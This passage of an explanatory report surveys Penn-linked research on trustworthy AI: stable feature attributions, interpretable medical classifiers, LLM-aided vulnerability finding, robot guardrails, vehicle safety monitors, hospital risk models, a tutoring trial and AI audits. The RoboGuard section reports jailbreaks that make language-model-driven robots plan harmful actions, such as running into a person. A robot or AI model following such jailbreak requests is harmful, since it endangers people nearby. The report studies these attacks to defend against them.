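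Anton Xue, Alur and Wong had already addressed this in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), with a guarantee that no small addition would change the answer. To get it, they replaced the model with an average of its outputs over many randomly masked versions of the input. They described the loss of accuracy as small, but the 2025 paper, which Xue and Wong also co-wrote, describes the trade-off as severe.

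The newer method tests the model without changing it. It adds random patches to the explanation, up to a chosen number, and records how often the model's answer stays the same. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 trials, regardless of the model's size. Another version takes only 59 trials. If the answer stays the same in all 59, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the possible additions would change it. This guarantee is weaker than the 2023 one, which allowed no exceptions.

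The researchers applied the method to image models on 2,000 photographs and to the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Each explanation consisted of the top-scoring quarter of the features. On images, LIME and SHAP gave the most stable explanations, ahead of gradient-based methods, and every method beat a random choice of patches. On text, the methods were hard to tell apart.

However, a model's explanations can easily be stable for bad reasons. A model that answered "turtle" to every photograph would have perfectly stable explanations. The test also blanks out most patches of the pictures it shows the model, which is a distribution shift, so an unstable answer may be partly caused by the blanks.

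### Models that are explainable by design

Feature attributions explain an answer after the model has given it. René Vidal's group works on information pursuit, in which the model reaches its answer through a short chain of questions that serves as the explanation.

At each step, the model selects the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. With 20 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten and ten gives one bit of information. "Is it a zebra?" gives only about 0.29 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. Five well-chosen questions are enough to identify any of the 20.

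Choosing the next question well requires a good estimate of the model's uncertainty, but the probabilities from language models are often badly calibrated. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) instead measured uncertainty by the size of a conformal prediction set, which is a list of candidates. Their algorithm, which Vidal, Hassani and Edgar Dobriban worked on together, picks the question that should leave the shortest list on average. This has some mathematical backing, since a short list with high coverage limits the remaining uncertainty.

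In the main test, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B played 20 Questions using a set of 20 animals. The results below are for games in which the model made up its own questions.

| Method | Answers allowed | Average number of questions | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thought (a rival method) | Yes or no | 13.6 | 57% |
| Information pursuit | Yes or no | 11.4 | 31% |
| Conformal version | Yes or no | 11.9 | 37% |
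| Information pursuit | Free text | 10.0 | 65% |
| Conformal version | Free text | 10.6 | 83% |

Chan and colleagues highlight a gain of nearly 45% over Uncertainty of Thought, which plans several questions ahead but works only with yes-or-no answers. That figure compares 83% with 57%, so it combines the effects of the method and of richer answers. With yes-or-no answers, Uncertainty of Thought performed clearly better. The fairer comparison is 83% against 65%, though the ordinary version's accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points over five runs.

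The second test used questions from US medical licensing exams, with one language model playing the doctor and another the patient. The conformal version was more accurate than ordinary information pursuit in internal medicine and pediatrics and about as accurate in neurology, where its prediction sets also contained the right answer less often than intended. The researchers blame the small number of calibration cases (36).

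The theory has a gap here too, because the proof would need a guarantee for the particular chain of questions asked so far, and there are too many possible chains to calibrate each one. Chan and colleagues instead used a guarantee averaged over random chains, and coverage fell short in some of the 20 Questions games as well. The medical test was also easier than a consultation, because the researchers built the list of possible questions from facts already in the patient's record. A reader can see every question and answer, but the step from the answers to the diagnosis still happens inside a language model.

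Callison-Burch and Yatskar's image classifiers make that last step visible. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), written with the radiology researcher James Gee, presents a system called KnoBo. An ASSET gift partly funded the work. KnoBo uses GPT-4 to generate about 150 concepts from medical articles, phrased as questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" A small classifier estimates whether each concept is present in the image. The diagnosis is a weighted sum of those estimates, so a doctor can see how much each one counted. Training also nudges each weight toward the sign that a language model predicts from medical knowledge.

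The researchers tested KnoBo under a distribution shift designed to be severe. In one dataset, the training images with a disease all came from one hospital source and those without it from another, and the test images reversed this pattern. A model that had learned to recognize the source would get nearly everything wrong. Other datasets used the same kind of reversal with sex, age, race, body position or skin color. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Same" means the test images followed the training pattern, and "ordinary" refers to separate datasets with no planted pattern.

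| Model | X-ray, same | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, same | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image model (ViT) | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| ViT trained on KnoBo's concept data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

KnoBo beat the standard model by 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. Most of the X-ray gain seems to come from the medical knowledge in the training data rather than the readable structure, because an opaque model trained on the same concept data reached 55.1%. The structure mattered more for skin lesions, although KnoBo scored about six points lower than the standard model on ordinary skin images.

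These are also two-way choices with balanced classes, so guessing gets 50%. KnoBo's 58.8% is a much less harmful failure than 17%, but it is far too low for diagnosing patients. When the planted pattern was the patient's age, KnoBo scored 38.8%, which is worse than guessing and means that it was still partly following the pattern.

A concept's name does not prove that the classifier detects that concept. Two medical students rated the X-ray concepts drawn from the research database PubMed at 3.70 out of 4 for relevance, but 2.77 for whether someone could verify them from the image. Language models also produced the training labels, using radiologists' reports for the X-rays and machine-written captions for the skin images.

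### Language models joined to program analysis

KnoBo gets its structure from medical texts, while Naik's neurosymbolic work uses a program as the structure. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) introduced a programming language for neurosymbolic systems. In the digit-adding example from earlier, training needs only the correct sums. If the sum is 7, eight ordered pairs of digits could have produced it, and Scallop tracks these pairs so that training can push the network toward them. On eight tasks from the research literature, Scallop matched or beat the accuracy of leading models with less training data. Someone has to know the rule (here, addition) and write it down.

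Writing rules by hand is the bottleneck in finding security flaws. CodeQL, a standard analysis tool, traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without passing a safety check. It needs lists of the functions that bring in untrusted input and the functions that are dangerous, and people have to compile these for every software library. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) uses a language model to compile the lists instead. The model also reviews the paths CodeQL reports and discards those that seem harmless. In one Java library, CodeQL reported eight paths using the new lists. The model discarded five, and the real flaw was among the three it kept.

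The test set contained 120 known flaws in Java projects averaging 300,000 lines of code. CodeQL alone found 27 of them, while IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. On average, about 85% of IRIS's alarms were false, compared with about 90% of CodeQL's, so a developer using IRIS would still have to read six or seven alarms for each real flaw. IRIS also found four previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of 30 projects.

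A test in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025), a paper on a competing system, supports the same conclusion. CodeQL with IRIS's lists found 68 of 132 flaws and raised 324 false alarms, so about 83% of its reports were false.

IRIS did much worse in a newer test from Naik's own group. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared tools on 176 flaws of 42 kinds using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. IRIS scored 0.048, below CodeQL's 0.073. One possible reason is the wider range of flaws. IRIS started with four kinds, and its second version added only seven more in July 2025, according to the project's *IRIS* page.

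QLCoder itself scored 0.7, but it writes searches for flaws that are already known, while IRIS has to find flaws that nobody has reported yet. The gap between 0.7 and 0.048 is therefore weak evidence of which design is better. QLCoder gives an AI agent the public report of a flaw and the repaired code, and the agent writes a CodeQL search for that flaw, revising it up to ten times. The search counts as successful if it flags the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one. QLCoder succeeded for 53.4% of the flaws, compared with 10% for the same agent, Claude Code, without QLCoder's tools and feedback. Such a search can check that an old flaw hasn't come back, or look for similar ones elsewhere.

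## Tests with robots, patients, students and public platforms

The projects in this section come closer to real use than most of the work above, some much more than others. The robot study used a physical robot as well as simulation, and the medical studies used past records. Only the tutoring trial measured what happened to people who used the system.

### Robots and vehicles

Some robots now use a language model to turn a user's typed request into a list of commands, such as "go to region 4", which ordinary software carries out. Hassani, George Pappas and their coauthors had already shown that people can mislead such robots into dangerous behavior, including robots sold to the public. SmoothLLM, the same group's defense for chatbots, works on the wording of a request, but the harm a robot can do often depends on its surroundings. For example, a robot parked in a doorway is usually a nuisance,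 but during a fire it could kill someone.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safeguard that takes the robot's surroundings into account. Before the robot is switched on, its designer writes a few general rules and lists the commands the robot understands. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to physically harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas.

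As the robot moves, it maps places, objects and people, and the routes between them. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step, and writes formal specifications for the robot's surroundings. If someone is standing in region 3, for example, "do not harm anyone" might become "never go to region 3". This second model never sees the user's messages, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it.

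In the last step, which uses no language model, software converts the specifications into a finite-state machine and feeds it the planned commands one at a time. If the machine finishes in a safe state, the robot follows the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan based on the safety specifications alone. Ravichandran and colleagues say this follows the user's plan as far as safety allows, but the algorithm in their paper either keeps the whole plan or replaces it.

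They proved that this last step never passes a plan that violates the specifications. The proof doesn't cover whether the specifications are right, and wrong specifications caused the failures in the tests. In some scenes, for example, the second model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

The simulated tests used maps of a laboratory, an office floor and the grounds of an office park, with objects added and removed at random. Each attack had 210 trials covering seven kinds of harmful behavior. The table shows how often the robot's planner complied with a harmful request.

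| Setting | Type of harmful request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation | Simple jailbreak | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulation | Automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation | Automated jailbreak, with full view of RoboGuard's workings | Not tested | 5.2% |
| Real robot | Plain request | 0% | 0% |
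| Real robot | Automated jailbreak | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks, though there were only ten of them in each setting.

The physical tests used a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, and 35 harmful requests. Zero failures in 35 independent trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and these trials weren't fully independent because they used five wordings for each of seven behaviors. The researchers say the results were better on the real robot because they could create harder scenes in simulation.

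In one physical test, the robot was asked to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new specification and blocked the approach. This is sensible behavior, but it depends on the robot's perception, because RoboGuard can't protect a person who is missing from the map.

The planner and the second model were both GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Because RoboGuard used the same model for both, its advantage came from how it arranged the models and the formal check. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of unsafe plans on the office maps from 4.3% to 12.8%, and also making the model's output more random raised it to 25.7%.

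RoboGuard checks a plan against a map. Insup Lee's group has worked on alarms that predict trouble while a vehicle is moving. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that distribution shift, which many such alarms look for, is the wrong thing to watch because a controller can often cope with unfamiliar conditions. They simulated a cart balancing a pole and changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the altered simulations, the cart moved very differently than in training, but the pole stayed up.

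Their monitor instead predicts the vehicle's path and calculates the margin by which that path would satisfy or violate a formal specification. For a car, this margin could be the smallest predicted gap to an obstacle minus the gap required for safety. A negative margin means a violation. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor also gives a range for the margin.

Ordinary conformal prediction can't guarantee such a range under distribution shift, so Lin and colleagues used an adaptive version that widens the range after each miss and narrows it after each hit. The rule is δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ), where δ is the target miss rate, δₜ the current setting, γ the step size, and eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A lower setting gives a wider range. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. These changes balance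 at nine hits per miss, which matches the 10% target.

This method needs no assumption about road conditions, but its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses could still cluster in the seconds before a crash. If the setting starts at 10%, the theorem guarantees that the actual miss rate will be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions, and within 0.9 points after 10,000.

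Wide ranges also cause false alarms. To reduce these, the monitor learns additional predictors for new conditions and chooses among them as it runs. Lin and colleagues tested it in two case studies, one with a small F1Tenth race car and fixed obstacles and one with a race car and moving obstacles. They report that combining the additional predictors with adaptive ranges gave timely warning of a high share of collisions, with a smaller loss of precision than adaptive ranges alone. Lee and Lin's project poster, *Distribution Shift in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), makes the slightly more modest claim of "timely alarms with competitive recall".

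The conditions were idealized because the monitor had error-free data on the map, the car's state and the obstacles. On a public road, getting that information is much of the difficulty. The PRECISE Center (2025) announced that the paper was nominated for the best paper award at a major conference on cyber-physical systems.

### Patients

In October 2024, Healthcare Innovation's *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024) reported the federal award that started Alur's medical project. The project's results so far include two papers on prediction from stored records, both of which acknowledge the grant.

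*Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is about whether a patient's risk score changes for no good reason. If a sepsis warning jumps from 20% to 70% and back within ten minutes, with no new symptoms, nurses will soon learn to ignore it. Standard accuracy scores don't measure this instability, so the paper introduces CAREBench, a benchmark with six prediction tasks on three public collections of past hospital records.

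They replayed each patient's record, added or removed the latest measurements, and watched how the risk score changed. For every two predictions made within ten minutes of each other, they divided the change in risk by the time between them. The average is the instability score in the table below, and a lower score means steadier predictions. AUROC, the accuracy measure, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the event than to one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

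| Model | Sepsis, AUROC | Sepsis, instability | Death in hospital, AUROC | Death in hospital, instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.689 | 0.0494 | 0.812 | 0.0104 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.694 | 0.0202 | 0.807 | 0.0197 |
| Mamba (small neural network) | 0.614 | 0.0420 | 0.787 | 0.0276 |
| GPT-2 (small neural network) | 0.656 | 0.0150 | 0.760 | 0.0320 |
| GPT-2, predicting the record step by step | 0.658 | 0.0001 | 0.711 | 0.0001 |
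| Qwen3-32B (language model, no task training) | 0.615 | 0.1375 | 0.861 | 0.3035 |

Qwen3-32B was the best at predicting death in hospital but by far the least stable. Keoliya and colleagues say that it was ten times as unstable as the other models across all tasks. That is true for death in hospital but overstated for sepsis, where it was less than three times as unstable as XGBoost.

The step-by-step version of GPT-2 was almost perfectly steady, but this is hard to interpret because a model that ignored every new measurement would get a perfect score, and a patient's estimated risk should rise suddenly if they deteriorate suddenly. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't yet distinguish justified changes from random ones.

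Every model predicted sepsis poorly. Only 3.6% of the patients in that test developed sepsis within the prediction window, and the best average precision was about 0.09, so most alarms would be false. Keoliya and colleagues also note that many commercial sepsis models have done well in validation but failed to generalize to real hospitals.

The second paper, *CAMEL* (Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), presents a language model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Alur, Naik and Wong wrote the paper with their students and the cardiologists Rajat Deo and Sameed Khatana, and Amazon's gift to ASSET partly funded the work. Earlier models of this kind typically read ten seconds of an ECG and describe the current rhythm. The CAMEL model can read much longer recordings because it compresses each second of signal from each electrode channel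 into a single token, the unit in which a language model processes text.

In the main test, CAMEL forecast whether a normal heart rhythm would turn into atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two disorders of the heart's upper chambers, within one to ten minutes. The recordings came from a public dataset. Forecasts were better with longer recordings and worse for events further ahead. Velingker and colleagues report that CAMEL outperformed models trained specifically for the task by 12.4% and other ECG language models by 21.1%. The first comparison is fairer, since CAMEL had learned forecasting from the same dataset and the other language models hadn't.

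CAMEL also gives reasons for its forecasts, such as irregular gaps between beats. Cardiologists checked the list of warning signs used in training, but another language model, Gemini, wrote the example explanations. CAMEL may therefore have learned to produce plausible medical reasons without using them to make its forecasts. Wong's group raised the same concern about feature attributions.

Atrial fibrillation is serious but rarely stops a heart within minutes. The rhythms more likely to do so start in the lower chambers. For these, CAMEL was tested only on recognition, using about 1,000 recordings from Penn's intensive care units. It scored 67.5 out of 100 on F1, compared with 34.1 for the best rival.

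Forecasting those rhythms seems to be the next step. Syfrah (2024), a website that republishes clinical trial records, lists a Penn study that is very probably part of Alur's project, judging by its aims and its three groups of patients. It started in November 2025, should run until November 2028 and aims to include 300,000 patients. The cardiology part aims to predict cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping. The project's announcement instead mentioned heart attacks, which are usually caused by a blockage of the heart's blood supply and can lead to cardiac arrest.

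The other two parts will compare the breast cancer model with a mortality prediction tool that Penn already uses in routine care, and the sepsis model with widely used commercial models. The study is retrospective and observational, so it analyzes existing records and does not change patients' treatment. Its three primary outcomes are better learning algorithms, explanations and safety guarantees, rather than changes in patients' health.

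A smaller Penn study, Abramson Cancer Center's *Assessing Perceptions of ML Explanations by Medical Oncologists*, would survey about 50 clinicians who treat lung cancer. They would compare a neurosymbolic model's explanations with those of standard methods, using simulated patients. It is unclear whether this study belongs to the same project.

On the published evidence, none of these medical tools has changed patient care. Lee's monitor hasn't either, since its tests involved cars.

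### Students

The strongest evidence about effects on people comes from education. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Alp Sungu led a randomized trial of GPT-4 as a mathematics tutor, as equal contributors. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports the results, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

The trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, from the ninth to the eleventh grade. They had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. There were three groups:

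- The control group practiced with textbooks and class notes.
- The GPT Base group also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT.
- The GPT Tutor group had a version set up to give hints without giving away the answer.

All three groups later took a test on the same material without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reported the following differences from the control group.

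| Group | Correct answers in practice | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

These are relative changes. If the control group had solved 30 of 100 practice problems, GPT Base students would have solved about 44 and GPT Tutor students about 68. If the control group had then averaged 60 on the test, GPT Base students would have averaged about 50.

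Bastani and colleagues attribute the drop to students using the unguarded chatbot as a "crutch" to get through the problems without practicing the skill that the test measured. Practice scores were therefore a misleading sign of learning, and a school that looked only at them would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well.

The guarded version largely removed the harm and more than doubled students' practice scores, but it did not make them better at mathematics than students who had practiced alone. The trial is good evidence that a tutor's design matters, but it gives weaker support for using an AI tutor at all.

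Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute the differences to the chatbots than it would be in a survey of students who chose to use AI. The result may not generalize widely, because it comes from one school and a few sessions per class, with a model that is now more than three years old. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but that might not help, because students can copy correct answers as easily as wrong ones.

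### Public platforms

In all the studies so far, the researchers controlled the system they were testing or had direct access to it. Researchers rarely have that control or access with a social media company's content filter or an employer's hiring software, so Metaxa's lab uses AI audits instead. Metaxa explains in Scheffler's profile that the auditor infers from the system's outputs how it works and how it affects society.

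To test whether a résumé-screening tool treats men and women differently, an auditor could write 500 résumés and submit each one twice, under a man's name and under a woman's. If the tool recommended 60% of the men's copies for interview and 52% of the women's, the name would be the likely cause, because nothing else differed. A gap of eight points would rarely arise by chance with 500 pairs but easily could with 50, so an audit that is too small can miss real discrimination or report a difference that isn't there.

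The main attraction of this approach is that it needs no access to the model's code or training data. The audit in the example would show that the tool treats the names differently, but not which part of the tool was responsible. The auditor would also learn nothing about age or disability without testing for them. And if the company updated the tool the following week, someone would have to repeat the audit.

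Metaxa's recent book on the subject grew partly out of a legal case. A lawyer at a human rights organization had contacted Metaxa about a settlement with a large social media platform that used AI to filter content. The book is a joint work by eleven authors, who call themselves the Marquand House Collective, and not a product of Metaxa's lab or of ASSET. *Auditing AI* (2026), an announcement from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with which several of the authors have ties, summarizes the book's argument that AI systems should undergo robust audits to protect the public and that companies can also benefit from the results.

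In *Auditing AI*, Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues build their case around well-known failures, including drones that mistakenly targeted civilians, false arrests after facial recognition misidentified people with dark skin, and hiring software that preferred men. They then describe audits that led to changes in government policy or company practice. In a very favorable review, *Auditing AI* (2026), the academic network HASTAC praises the book for showing readers what they can do to gain some control over AI.

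The examples of successful audits are important to the argument because a company can ignore an unwelcome result unless a regulator, a court or its customers penalize it for doing so. The book therefore covers how to carry out an audit, how to interpret it and what the options are for acting on it.
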